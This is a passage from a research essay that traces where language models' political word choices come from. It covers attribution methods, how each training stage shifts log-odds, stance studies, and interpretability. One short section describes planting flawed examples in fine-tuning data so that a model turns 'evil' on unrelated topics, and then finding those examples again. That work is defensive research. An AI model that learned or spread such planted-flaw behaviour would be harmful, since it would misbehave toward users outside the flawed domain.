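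The method takes a model, a training document, a test text x and a direction. It first calculates the concept's strength, f(x) = v · a(x), where a(x) is the list of activations for the test text. It then puts the gradient of that strength into the influence formula:

influence(z, v) = ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

The output is a score for each document, with a positive score meaning that the document strengthens the concept.

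To test the method, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half had flaws, such as bad medical advice, that can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. On all four datasets, Concept Influence was better than ordinary influence functions at finding the examples responsible for the bad behavior.

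Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, about the same as for ordinary influence functions. A much simpler version, which only measures how strongly the document itself activates the concept, took 57 seconds. On real conversation data, a model trained on the 5% of examples that the simple version rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and its evil score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. But the simple version sometimes failed completely on flawed mathematics solutions, which can make a model behave badly even though they don't look malicious.

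A political direction might serve as the target when tracing a word choice to training documents. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one random tweet from each party, the direction ranks the pair correctly 94.5% of the time. But the parties' tweets differ in subject and stance as well as vocabulary, so documents that score highly might be about gun control and contain neither name for immigrants.

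A direction for one term pair should come from texts that differ only in the term. The last layer already contains such a direction. A model computes a token's probability by multiplying the final activations by that token's weights, so multiplying them by the difference between the weights for two single-token words gives the words' log-odds. Using that direction would give nearly the same result as using φ. An earlier layer could add something new if it contained a direction for the kind of prose in which people write "undocumented". The highest-scoring documents would then be the ones that led the model to answer in that kind of prose.

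### Many weak documents

A fact about an obscure person may depend on a few pages, but a preference between two common words may depend on millions, each with a tiny effect. In this invented case, every document in a group has the same effect on the log-odds of "undocumented" over "illegal":

| Documents | Number | Effect of each | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays defending "illegal" | 30 | −0.005 | −0.15 |
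| Guides recommending "undocumented" | 20 | +0.004 | +0.08 |
| Ordinary articles using "undocumented" | 2,000,000 | +0.0000008 | +1.60 |
| Ordinary articles using "illegal" | 1,500,000 | −0.0000003 | −0.45 |

Together, the documents raise the log-odds of "undocumented" by 1.08, yet the ten most influential are all essays defending "illegal". Among the documents that favor "undocumented", the top ten are all guides, and their combined effect is 0.04, about 2% of the total effect in that direction. A reader of this second list would attribute the default to activists, although it comes almost entirely from routine reporting.

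The effect of a group of documents can be easier to estimate than the effect of one document. Suppose that the typical error for each ordinary article is ten times its true effect, and that the errors are independent. A single article's score is then too noisy to be useful, but the errors largely cancel over two million articles, leaving an uncertainty of about 0.01 in the total of 1.60. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if the method underestimates every article's effect by half, the total is too low by 0.80 no matter how many articles there are.

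Adding up individual effects also fails when the group is a large part of the evidence. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that standard influence functions miss interactions among a group's members. Their effect can be large even in the earlier invented corpus, where the explanatory articles contained 150 uses of "undocumented" and 50 of "illegal". For a model that reproduces those proportions, removing one use of "undocumented" lowers the log-odds by 0.0067. Multiplying by 140 predicts that removing 140 uses would lower them by 0.94. But that removal would leave 10 uses of "undocumented" and 50 of "illegal", so the log-odds would fall by 2.7, from 1.1 to −1.6.

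Evidence from fine-tuning also suggests that diffuse influences are hard to isolate. The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports attempts to weaken broad behaviors by removing the training data that seemed most responsible. Across several methods and removal thresholds, this often weakened the behaviors less than removing data at random. Concept Influence succeeded mostly on datasets in which half the examples had a planted flaw. A default noun is probably more like the broad behaviors, because no one planted a separate set of documents to produce it.

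A sensible procedure would be to divide the corpus by publisher, date and kind of text, score a random sample from each group, and then check the largest estimates by retraining small models without the corresponding groups. Sampling is necessary because one machine would need more than a century to score Olmo 2's 3.2 billion training documents at the speed Kowal and colleagues report for influence functions. Grouping documents automatically by the concepts they activate in a model, as Kowal and colleagues did, could reveal groups that a researcher wouldn't think of.

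### Whether the methods agree

If several methods identified the same documents, an investigator could have some confidence in the list. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested for such agreement among 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, a model's internal states, separate models that measure similarity of meaning, and shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each and scored 1,000 documents for every resulting model.

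One test was whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method measured shared words and the other measured similarity of meaning. Full rankings agreed even less, and the correlation between gradient methods and similarity of meaning was negligible.

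These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, so one family could still be right, but nobody can tell which without retraining. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. The temptation would be strong in a dispute over whether activists or newspapers taught a chatbot to say "undocumented".

A single method can also give different results from one training run to the next. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a program that recognizes handwritten digits. Existing methods gave an image a high influence score when it came early in training, but a much lower score when the researchers moved it later and left the order of the other images unchanged.

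Their own method, f-INE, measures influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish training with a set of documents from training without it. At many points during a single training run, f-INE compares the gradient for a test question with the gradients for two random batches, one with the suspect documents added and one without them. The less the two resulting sets of similarity values overlap, the larger the influence score, μ. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the missing documents only 26% of the time if μ is 1, but 91% of the time if μ is 3.

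To test f-INE on political opinions, Panda and colleagues added 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to the fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B. Negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, though each subject had only ten test questions. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the Biden examples, compared with the 20% expected from random selection and 44% for LESS, a method that averages the similarities. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between training runs over the whole dataset.

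This is useful evidence that attribution can find political slant in training data, but the study measured sentiment, not word choice. The conditions were also favorable, since the dataset was small and included examples written to steer the model. Even so, f-INE ranked more than a third of those examples outside the top fifth.

### What outsiders can't trace

Each method depends on access that few developers give:

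| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Training data, the full training recipe and enough computing power |
| Text matching | Training data |
| Influence functions | Training data and the model's weights (its internal numbers) |
| Trajectory methods | Training data in its original order, and weights from many points in the run |
| Concept Influence | Training data, weights and a direction for the concept |

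The Olmo models meet most of these requirements. Many other open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen, come without their full training data. A researcher can still calculate how strongly a public news article would push such a model toward "undocumented", but can't be sure that the developer trained on that article.

Outsiders can't use any of these methods on closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini because they have neither the weights nor the training data. The companies could run them privately, but outsiders would have to take the results on trust. Tracing the same word in Olmo would show only where Olmo's preference came from, since other developers may have used different sources. Waight and colleagues' completion test does work on closed models, but it needs phrases distinctive enough to point to Chinese state media. "Undocumented immigrants" appears in so many places that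 a model completing the phrase wouldn't identify a particular publisher.

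## What changes between the base model and the tuned model

Researchers can also trace a default to a stage of training instead of to documents, which takes far less work. With a copy of the model from the end of each stage, they can give every copy the same half-written sentence and see at which stage the log-odds changed. The Allen Institute publishes such copies of its Olmo models. Many other developers of open-weight models release only the base model and the finished assistant, which still allows a before-and-after comparison.

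### Adding up the stages

Let L stand for the log-odds of "undocumented" over "illegal". The log-odds that a user meets are then

L(final) = L(base) + [L(fine-tuned) − L(base)] + [L(preference-trained) − L(fine-tuned)] + [L(final) − L(preference-trained)]

The three brackets are the changes due to supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the system prompt. With invented probabilities for one sentence opening, the calculation looks like this:

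| Version | "undocumented" | "illegal" | Either term | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.2 | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.1 | +0.9 |
| After preference training | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 1.4 | +0.3 |
| With a system prompt | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

The sum is 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.7. Preference training made the model favor one of the two words more strongly, but also made it less likely to use either. The system prompt nearly eliminated both words.

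The sum is exact because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. It would be just as exact if the numbers in the table were random, so its exactness is not evidence about causes.

### Why the changes are not shares of the cause

Suppose that the fine-tuning examples use "undocumented" three times out of four and that the model learns this proportion perfectly. Its log-odds for "undocumented" will be 1.1 after fine-tuning, whatever they were before. A base model that starts at 0.2 gains 0.9, while one that starts at −1.0, perhaps because it was trained on a more conservative corpus, gains 2.1. In the sum, 0.2 of the result comes from the first base model, but replacing that model with the second would not change the assistant's default.

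Preference training works differently. Many methods reward the model for better-rated answers but penalize it for moving away from its state before the stage. A constant, β, sets the strength of the penalty. If this training ran to its ideal end point, any two answers a and b that differ only in the noun would satisfy

ln[p(a)/p(b)] after = ln[p(a)/p(b)] before + (r(a) − r(b))/β

where r is an answer's reward. If the answer with "undocumented" earns 0.03 more and β is 0.1, the log-odds rise by 0.3 from any starting point.

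In this idealized picture, fine-tuning sets the preference to 1.1 regardless of its earlier value, and preference training adds 0.3, so their order matters. Fine-tuning first gives 1.4, while preference training first gives 1.1.

Real models behave somewhat like this, at least for stance. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. The study began with eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with the Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix of answers brought every version to the middle. With a balanced mix, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model, left each version close to where it started. DPO undid an extreme preference only when a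 clear majority of the answers in the mix opposed it.

The team also tested GRPO, a method that samples several answers from the model and rewards the ones that score better than the rest. Models trained with DPO and then GRPO exaggerated the imbalance in their training answers less than models trained in the reverse order. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers nearly all agree, which leaves GRPO little to compare.

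Fine-tuning overwrote the models' old preference on questions the training examples covered. On other questions, their preferences shifted in the same direction, but less. Since fine-tuning sets contain little about immigration, a base model's nouns for that subject may survive fine-tuning better than these models' opinions did.

Even a clear jump in the log-odds during fine-tuning shows only when a preference changed, not where it came from. Liu and colleagues used their slanted Llama models to produce training text for smaller models, which picked up the slant even when that text contained no explicit opinion questions. A rise of 0.9 during fine-tuning could therefore come from the pretraining text, or the annotators, of the model that wrote the fine-tuning examples.

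### The political lean before and after tuning

Rozado's study of partisan phrases, the broadest comparison based on wording, covered six base models and 20 conversational ones. Both kinds of model used language closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans', but the base models leaned that way much less.

The scores' 0.80 correlation with ratings of news outlets is better evidence for the direction of the lean than for the size of the gap between base and tuned models, because the outlets all publish coherent prose and base models often don't write it. Rozado warns that a base model may ignore the instruction or produce nonsense, which adds noise and can make a real lean look smaller. If half of a base model's "policy recommendations" are unrelated text, the score partly reflects that text, and tuning might seem to create a lean that the base model already had.

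The scores are also weak evidence about any one noun. "Illegal immigrants" is on the Republican list, but it is one of 2,000 phrases, and 84% of the texts are comments on public figures.

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) measured sentiment instead of phrases and found the same pattern in three pairs of models. Answers to neutral questions were more favorable to Biden than to Trump by 0.127 points in the base models and 0.184 in the tuned ones.

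Later work on stance finds a larger difference. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put policy questions from a large election survey to base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They placed the answers on a scale where strong Democrats averaged −3.06 in the 2022 survey. The tuned models clustered around −2.75. The base models were mostly within a point of respondents who identified with neither party, though Llama was already at −1.73. Tuning moved Qwen left by 3.4 points, Falcon by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0.

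Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or greatly amplifies the partisan pattern. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, but a model that answers at random would also score near the center. The team's best evidence against randomness is that each model gave the same answer at least 85% of the time when the team reversed the order of "support" and "oppose". The team excluded a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always answered "support" in one order and "oppose" in the other.

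This result seems to conflict with the finding by Ceron and colleagues that Olmo's stances already matched its data after pretraining. Both can be true, because a correlation can stay high while tuning makes every position more extreme.

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found a way to get usable answers from most base models. They showed the model a Swiss member of parliament's answers to 60 questions and asked it to predict that person's answer to one more. They repeated this for up to 192 members, averaged the predictions, and measured bias as the gap between that average and the members' real answers.

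| Model | Average size of bias, base | Average size of bias, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8 points | 28.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.2 points | 9.4 points |
| OLMo 7B | 50.8 points | 46.0 points |

On some questions, the base and tuned models err in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. On whether a child does best with one parent at home full-time, the 70B base model overestimated agreement by 21 points and the tuned one underestimated it by 26.5. OLMo's figures mean little because its base version answered "no" to everything.

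For the same Llama 70B model, one study finds a clear move to the left and the other finds almost no change in average bias. The surveys cover different countries and questions, but the format probably matters too. When the model is given sixty answers from a real politician, it has a specific person's views to predict, which leaves less room for its own default. Tuning may mostly change what a model does without such guidance, which is also when it uses a default noun.

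### Which stage moves stance

A before-and-after comparison can't separate fine-tuning from preference training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, ran both stages themselves on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 base models, saving copies along the way. At each point, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic. The team then calculated two measures for each stance:

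- *Drift magnitude* is the average probability of the stance at the end of a stage minus its probability at the start.
- *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the stance comes close to its highest or lowest point.

The team compared two public datasets for fine-tuning. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains model-written examples of following instructions. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3B's answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

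The datasets differ in the same way. Of the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach a view of immigration. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, so in this case the effects of GPT-3.5's tuning carried over to a model tuned on WildChat.

They also report that preference training on standard datasets changes stance little, but their figures are less clear-cut. The table shows the percentage-point drop in the neutral share after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. PPO uses a separate reward model, while DPO and SimPO train directly on preference pairs.

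| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Immigration | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Climate change | 18 | 10 | 24 |

Fine-tuning produced the largest changes in stance, but preference training also had a noticeable effect. Under preference training with SimPO, the share of supportive answers rose by 18 points on immigration and 27 on climate change. The share of neutral answers on immigration fell by 17 points, almost half the size of the rise that fine-tuning on WildChat produced in Llama 3B.

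The changes were probably smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take similar positions. To check this, the team made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised Llama 3B's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO did not raise it. PPO's penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model prevented a shift, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

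When the preferred answers were opposing ones, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward them. The idealized formula predicts something similar. Adding 3 to the log-odds raises the probability of a stance from 40% to 93%, but one that starts at 5% rises only to 51%. A rare noun would likewise need a larger increase in log-odds than a common one to become the default.

The results for stance may not apply to word choice. Bhatia and colleagues found that preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in length, tone and writing style, and the choice between "undocumented" and "illegal" may be more a matter of style than of stance. Preference training could then change which word a model uses without changing its position, much as tuned models come to overuse certain words that have no political meaning.

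*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a bias toward harmless options stayed flat from the base model through fine-tuning, then rose sharply during DPO. A related Olmo model built for step-by-step reasoning went through the same stages without this rise. The first model's preference pairs compared chat answers, while the second's compared the quality of reasoning, so what the pairs compare seems to matter more than the use of DPO itself.

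### More neutral answers

Tuning can also make a model less willing to take a side. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models whether they supported or opposed each post, were neutral or were not sure. In all three families where the team compared a base model with its tuned version, neutral answers became more common:

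| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Osman and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models more neutral may explain the rise. Part of it could instead reflect how base models handle multiple choice, since a model that never picks "neutral" may be ignoring that option rather than holding an opinion on every post.

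The team asked about each post in five ways, and tuning had mixed effects on how often the answers agreed. For Gemma, agreement fell from 60.8% to 49.5%, but it barely changed when neutral and unsure answers were excluded (67.8% to 68.2%). The drop therefore came mostly from the tuned model switching between taking a side and staying neutral, rather than from contradicting itself more often.

A tuned model can give more neutral answers and also shift to the left. The election survey offered no neutral option, so a tuned model that would otherwise abstain had to pick a side, and it tended to pick the liberal one. Even in the study of politicians' posts, more than three quarters of each tuned model's answers were not neutral.

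Tuning could change a model's nouns in the same two ways at once. In the invented table, it raises the log-odds of one term over the other from 0.2 to 1.4 and lowers the chance of using either term from 0.44 to 0.30. A critic who counts only answers that use one of the terms would correctly report a growing slant, while a developer who counts all answers could correctly report growing neutrality.

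### Chatbot text in base models

It is no longer safe to treat a recent base model as a record of what people wrote before any assistant was involved, as all these comparisons do. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, note that nobody can rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on the output of other language models. They treat OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean baseline and compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests contaminated the air.

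Some developers add chatbot text to the training data on purpose, as the Olmo team does late in pretraining. The rest comes in with pages collected from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a sample of 5.1 million pages and after correcting for the errors of AI detectors, that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has recently grown by about 8 percentage points a year.

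Chatbot-written text in the base model's training data makes the effect of tuning look too small. Suppose that a base model trained only on human text would have log-odds of 0.2 for "undocumented" over the alternative term, and that chatbots choose "undocumented" three times out of four when they use either term. If chatbots wrote 24% of the relevant text, the probability of "undocumented" would be 0.76 × 0.55 + 0.24 × 0.75 ≈ 0.60, which raises the base model's log-odds to 0.4. If fine-tuning still ends at 1.1, its measured change drops from 0.9 to 0.7. The missing 0.2 comes from the tuning of earlier chatbots but would be attributed to the web.

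The true share for political text could be well above or below 24%. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected ones. A filter that favors established sites would reduce the share of AI text, while one that favors text resembling a chatbot's answers would increase it.

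Contamination can also be negligible for a particular phrase. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced chatbots' standard denials of being conscious through two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia's corpus predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, while OLMo 2's includes some. Even so, the denials were almost absent from the pretraining text and common in the fine-tuning examples, and fine-tuning made talking like an AI the default. "Undocumented immigrants" can't be traced as clearly, because people were writing it long before chatbots existed.

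Old base models avoid this problem, but comparing one such model, Pythia, with a 2026 assistant would mix the effects of tuning with six years of change in the language. Pythia's training text comes from before the government's latest reversal on "alien" and the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The better baseline is a new model trained only on pages from before 2022, then tuned with a current recipe.

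### Testing the terms themselves

Few, if any, published studies seem to compare a base model with its own tuned version on contested term pairs. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put such pairs into their questions but measured stance. Watson and colleagues measured the probabilities of rival words, but their nine models include no base model matched with its tuned version.

A test of social stereotypes is closer in form. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed OLMo 2 1B through its later stages with CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no preference. The model scored 59.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% late in the final stage. This suggests that a preference between near-identical sentences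 can be stable after supervised fine-tuning. But the score records only which sentence is more probable, not by how much. If DPO moved a term pair's log-odds from 1.1 to 1.4, as in the invented table, a score of this kind would not change.

Researchers could directly test what tuning changes, using few resources, by giving the same few hundred half-written sentences to the published copy of Olmo from each training stage. The chat format could affect the results a lot, because Šekrst found that tuned models largely went back to base-model behavior when the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the assistant's were missing.

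Such a test would show when the change happened. To learn whether the words in the fine-tuning examples caused it, the researcher could swap "undocumented" and "illegal" throughout Olmo's public fine-tuning set, repeat fine-tuning from the same base model, and check whether the log-odds shift accordingly. If they don't, the preference more likely comes from the base model, or from the kind of prose that fine-tuning teaches the assistant to write.

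## What tuning changes inside the network

A tuned model that always writes "undocumented immigrants" can still explain the phrase "illegal immigrants", which was common in its pretraining text, so tuning doesn't remove its knowledge of the phrase. Tuning might remove the model's internal distinction between the kinds of political text in which each phrase appears, or it might only stop that distinction from affecting the answer.

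The two possibilities can produce identical answers. Suppose that a model's internal activity gives each text a partisan score s, positive for text that resembles Republican writing, and that the base model's log-odds of "undocumented" over "illegal" are

L = 0.2 − 2s

A text with s = 0.5 then has log-odds of −0.8, and one with s = −0.5 has log-odds of 1.2. After tuning, both have log-odds of 1.1. Tuning could have moved both scores to −0.45 and left the formula unchanged, so the model no longer represents the difference between the texts. Or it could have left the scores at 0.5 and −0.5 and changed the formula to L = 1.1, so the model still represents the difference but it has no effect on the word. Researchers have to examine the activations to tell these cases apart.

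### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts something about a text from the activations at one layer of a model. Like the concept directions used to trace training documents, it gives each activation a weight, and a text's score is the weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights so that one of two kinds of text gets high scores and the other gets low ones.

Tam used such a probe to find the partisan direction, using congressional tweets. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 activations, and Tam trained a separate probe on each layer. Given one tweet from each party, probes on the earliest layers ranked the pair correctly 53% to 70% of the time. The figure passed 92% by layer 14 and changed little after that.

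When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and many tweets, such as Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus", contain no political clue. Still, the gap suggests that the model's activations contain political information that doesn't show up in its answers. A probe can't show whether the model uses that information.

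### Scores before and after tuning

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used the direction from layer 18 to compare the base and tuned versions of the same model on 84 unfinished sentences about contested policies, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak.

| Partisan score | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
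| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The range shrank more than fourfold, and the models' continuations changed too. After "Abortion access in America should be", the base model continued with "a right, not a privilege", while the tuned model began with "A complex and sensitive topic" and then summarized the arguments. The base model didn't always lean left, since it also predicted that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people".

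The base model's range depends heavily on one prompt, "The Heritage Foundation promotes", which had the highest score. Without it, the standard deviation would fall from 0.235 to about 0.20, still nearly three times the tuned model's, so the narrowing is not due to a single outlier. It is less clear what the narrowing means.

Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output. Taken alone, the narrower range fits the other possibility better, since the tuned model represents the prompts as more alike. The best evidence that partisan structure survives is how well the probe separates the two parties' tweets in the tuned model. These findings can both be true if the tuned model still represents the politics of a partisan tweet but represents most unfinished sentences in much the same way. Tam also altered the activations directly, and the results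 support a disconnection.

The main weakness is that the probe learned its direction only from the tuned model. The same direction could represent something else in the base model, and Tam warns against treating the base model's scores as Republican or Democratic. Without a second probe trained on the base model, the study can't establish how much partisan structure the base model had for tuning to preserve.

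Even in the tuned model, the scores are hard to interpret. Republican tweets average 0.080 and Democratic tweets average −0.086. The average prompt scores 0.169, which is more Republican than the average Republican tweet, yet Tam found the answers balanced.

The chat format may also explain some of the narrowing. The tuned model often began a new sentence instead of finishing the prompt, which suggests that it received the prompts as chat messages. If the scores came from the last token, as in the tweet study, that token may have been the same chat marker every time. That would make the activations more alike, regardless of how tuning affected the model's politics.

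Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and Tam notes that other developers' annotators and training methods may have different effects.

The tweets are a further limitation for contested terms because the two parties' tweets differ in more than their nouns. A better test would use passages on one subject, each cut off just before the author wrote "undocumented" or "illegal". A researcher would train one probe on the base model and another on the tuned model to predict the author's word. If both probes do equally well, but only the base model's log-odds follow the authors' usage, tuning has left the distinction in place and stopped the model from using it. If the tuned model's probe does worse, tuning has probably removed some of the distinction.

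### Features that go silent

A single direction can mix policy, tone and formatting. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations, h, as a constant plus a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction called a feature, each z is the strength of that feature in the text, and b is the constant. Most strengths are zero. Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features, with 64 active at a time. A researcher works out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

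Tam read the top 30 tweets for each of the features that best predicted party and picked out five features with recognizable political content, such as attacks on Biden or arguments about crime and inflation. In the base model, these features fired occasionally. The one for attacks on Biden fired on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and one for social justice fired on six prompts. In the tuned model, all five were at zero on all 84 prompts. The tuned model also used only 244 features from the dictionary, compared with 706 in the base model.

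This kind of autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a zero here does not necessarily mean that the feature is absent. If tuning strengthened features for formatting and tone, a weak policy feature could have dropped out of the top 64.

The labels are also uncertain. Three of the six prompts that activated the "social justice" feature were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. More generally, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the ordinary ones 0.90. A set of similar tweets is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a real component of the model.

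Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found a related problem when they built a shared dictionary of features for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the standard method, many features seemed to exist only in the chat model when the base model had them too. An improved method found features that were specific to the chat model, including some for false information and for refusals. Tam used a different kind of dictionary, so these errors may not apply, but the result is a reason to check whether an inactive feature is really gone.

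Another of Tam's findings may be more relevant to word choice. On 83 of the 84 prompts, the same feature contributed most to the tuned model's score. The tweets that activated it most covered unrelated subjects but shared a format of numbered points, citations and formal language. Tam interprets it as a style feature, which counts as Republican because most of those tweets came from Republicans. That would fit the idea that tuning changes a model's nouns by changing the kind of prose it writes.

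### Other comparisons of internal activity

Tuning preserves the directions for some concepts more than others. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied the same pair of Llama models as Tam. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones in the base model worked about as well in the tuned model as the tuned model's own probe, with differences of less than four percentage points. But the directions associated with refusing a request had little in common between the two models. A partisan direction could persist like the one for truth or change like the one for refusal, and training a probe on each model would be a fairly easy way to find out.

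*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* is closer to the question of contested terms because it measures the difference in log-probability between sentences with rival words, such as "lazy" and "diligent" after a mention of Italians. The researchers weakened the model's preference by adding random noise to the word that triggers the stereotype, then restored the original activations at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference returned. In three small model families, activations from the base model restored the tuned model's preference about as well as the tuned model's own did, and activations from the tuned model worked about as well in the base model. Tuning had changed the strength of the preferences only modestly, raising the one for professions by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and lowering it by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. This is good evidence that a preference between words can persist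 through tuning and keep much the same internal basis, though the study covered stereotypes, not political vocabulary.

Tuned models also appear to retain the word associations of both liberals and conservatives. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) measured where 9,493 common words fell on two scales in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one from conservative to liberal and one from bad to good. With no system prompt, the two scales had a correlation of only 0.02. When the prompt assigned a liberal viewpoint, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75). A conservative viewpoint reversed the relationship. Across eight tuned models, the differences between the two viewpoints resembled those between simpler word models trained separately on liberal and conservative texts (an average correlation of 0.64). The study included no base models, so it can't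 show whether tuning had weakened these associations.

Tuning can also change what a word represents. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3's activations for "black" and "white" from ambiguous word-association prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a word referred to race or color. The base model's activations indicated both meanings about equally, while the tuned model's were 52.2% less likely to indicate race. "Alien" also has two meanings, one legal and one from science fiction. If tuning weakened the legal meaning in general conversation, it would do more than make the model less likely to choose the word.

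None of these studies compares a base model with its tuned version on rival political terms. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, developed a method that finds differences between models without a list of subjects to look for. With it, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a tuned Qwen model and one for American exceptionalism in a tuned Llama. But the two models differed in both pretraining and tuning, so the comparison can't show which stage produced either feature.

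### Why forced-choice tests find a left lean

Tam found balanced answers, which seems to conflict with the many studies that find a left lean in tuned models. Tam's explanation is that those studies usually make a model agree or disagree with a statement, and its forced answers happen to match positions that the tests count as progressive. A model completing an unfinished sentence can instead list several views.

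The format matters, but it doesn't make the lean meaningless. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Six of seven base models were close to neutral. Tuning shifted six of the seven model families in the direction associated with the developer's country or region, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved from log-odds of −0.15 to 2.91 in favor of China. Seven families are a small sample, and the base models may have had preferences that the test didn't elicit. Even so, the pattern suggests that forced answers can reveal a lean that tuning created or made visible.

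The left lean also appears outside forced-choice questions. Rozado found that chat models' free-text answers were closer to the language of Democrats than of Republicans. Kozlowski and colleagues report that Tam's tuned Llama, without a system prompt, tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. Some of the statements they used concerned factual disputes such as climate change, where the position more common among liberals may be accurate.

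Even in an open answer, choosing a noun can amount to a forced choice. A model could list arguments for and against in-state tuition, write "undocumented students" throughout, and seem balanced to a reader who looks only at the arguments. If a lean appears in forced choices, the nouns in a balanced answer are a good place to look for it, unless the model avoids the competing terms.

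## Annotator instructions and annotators' own word preferences

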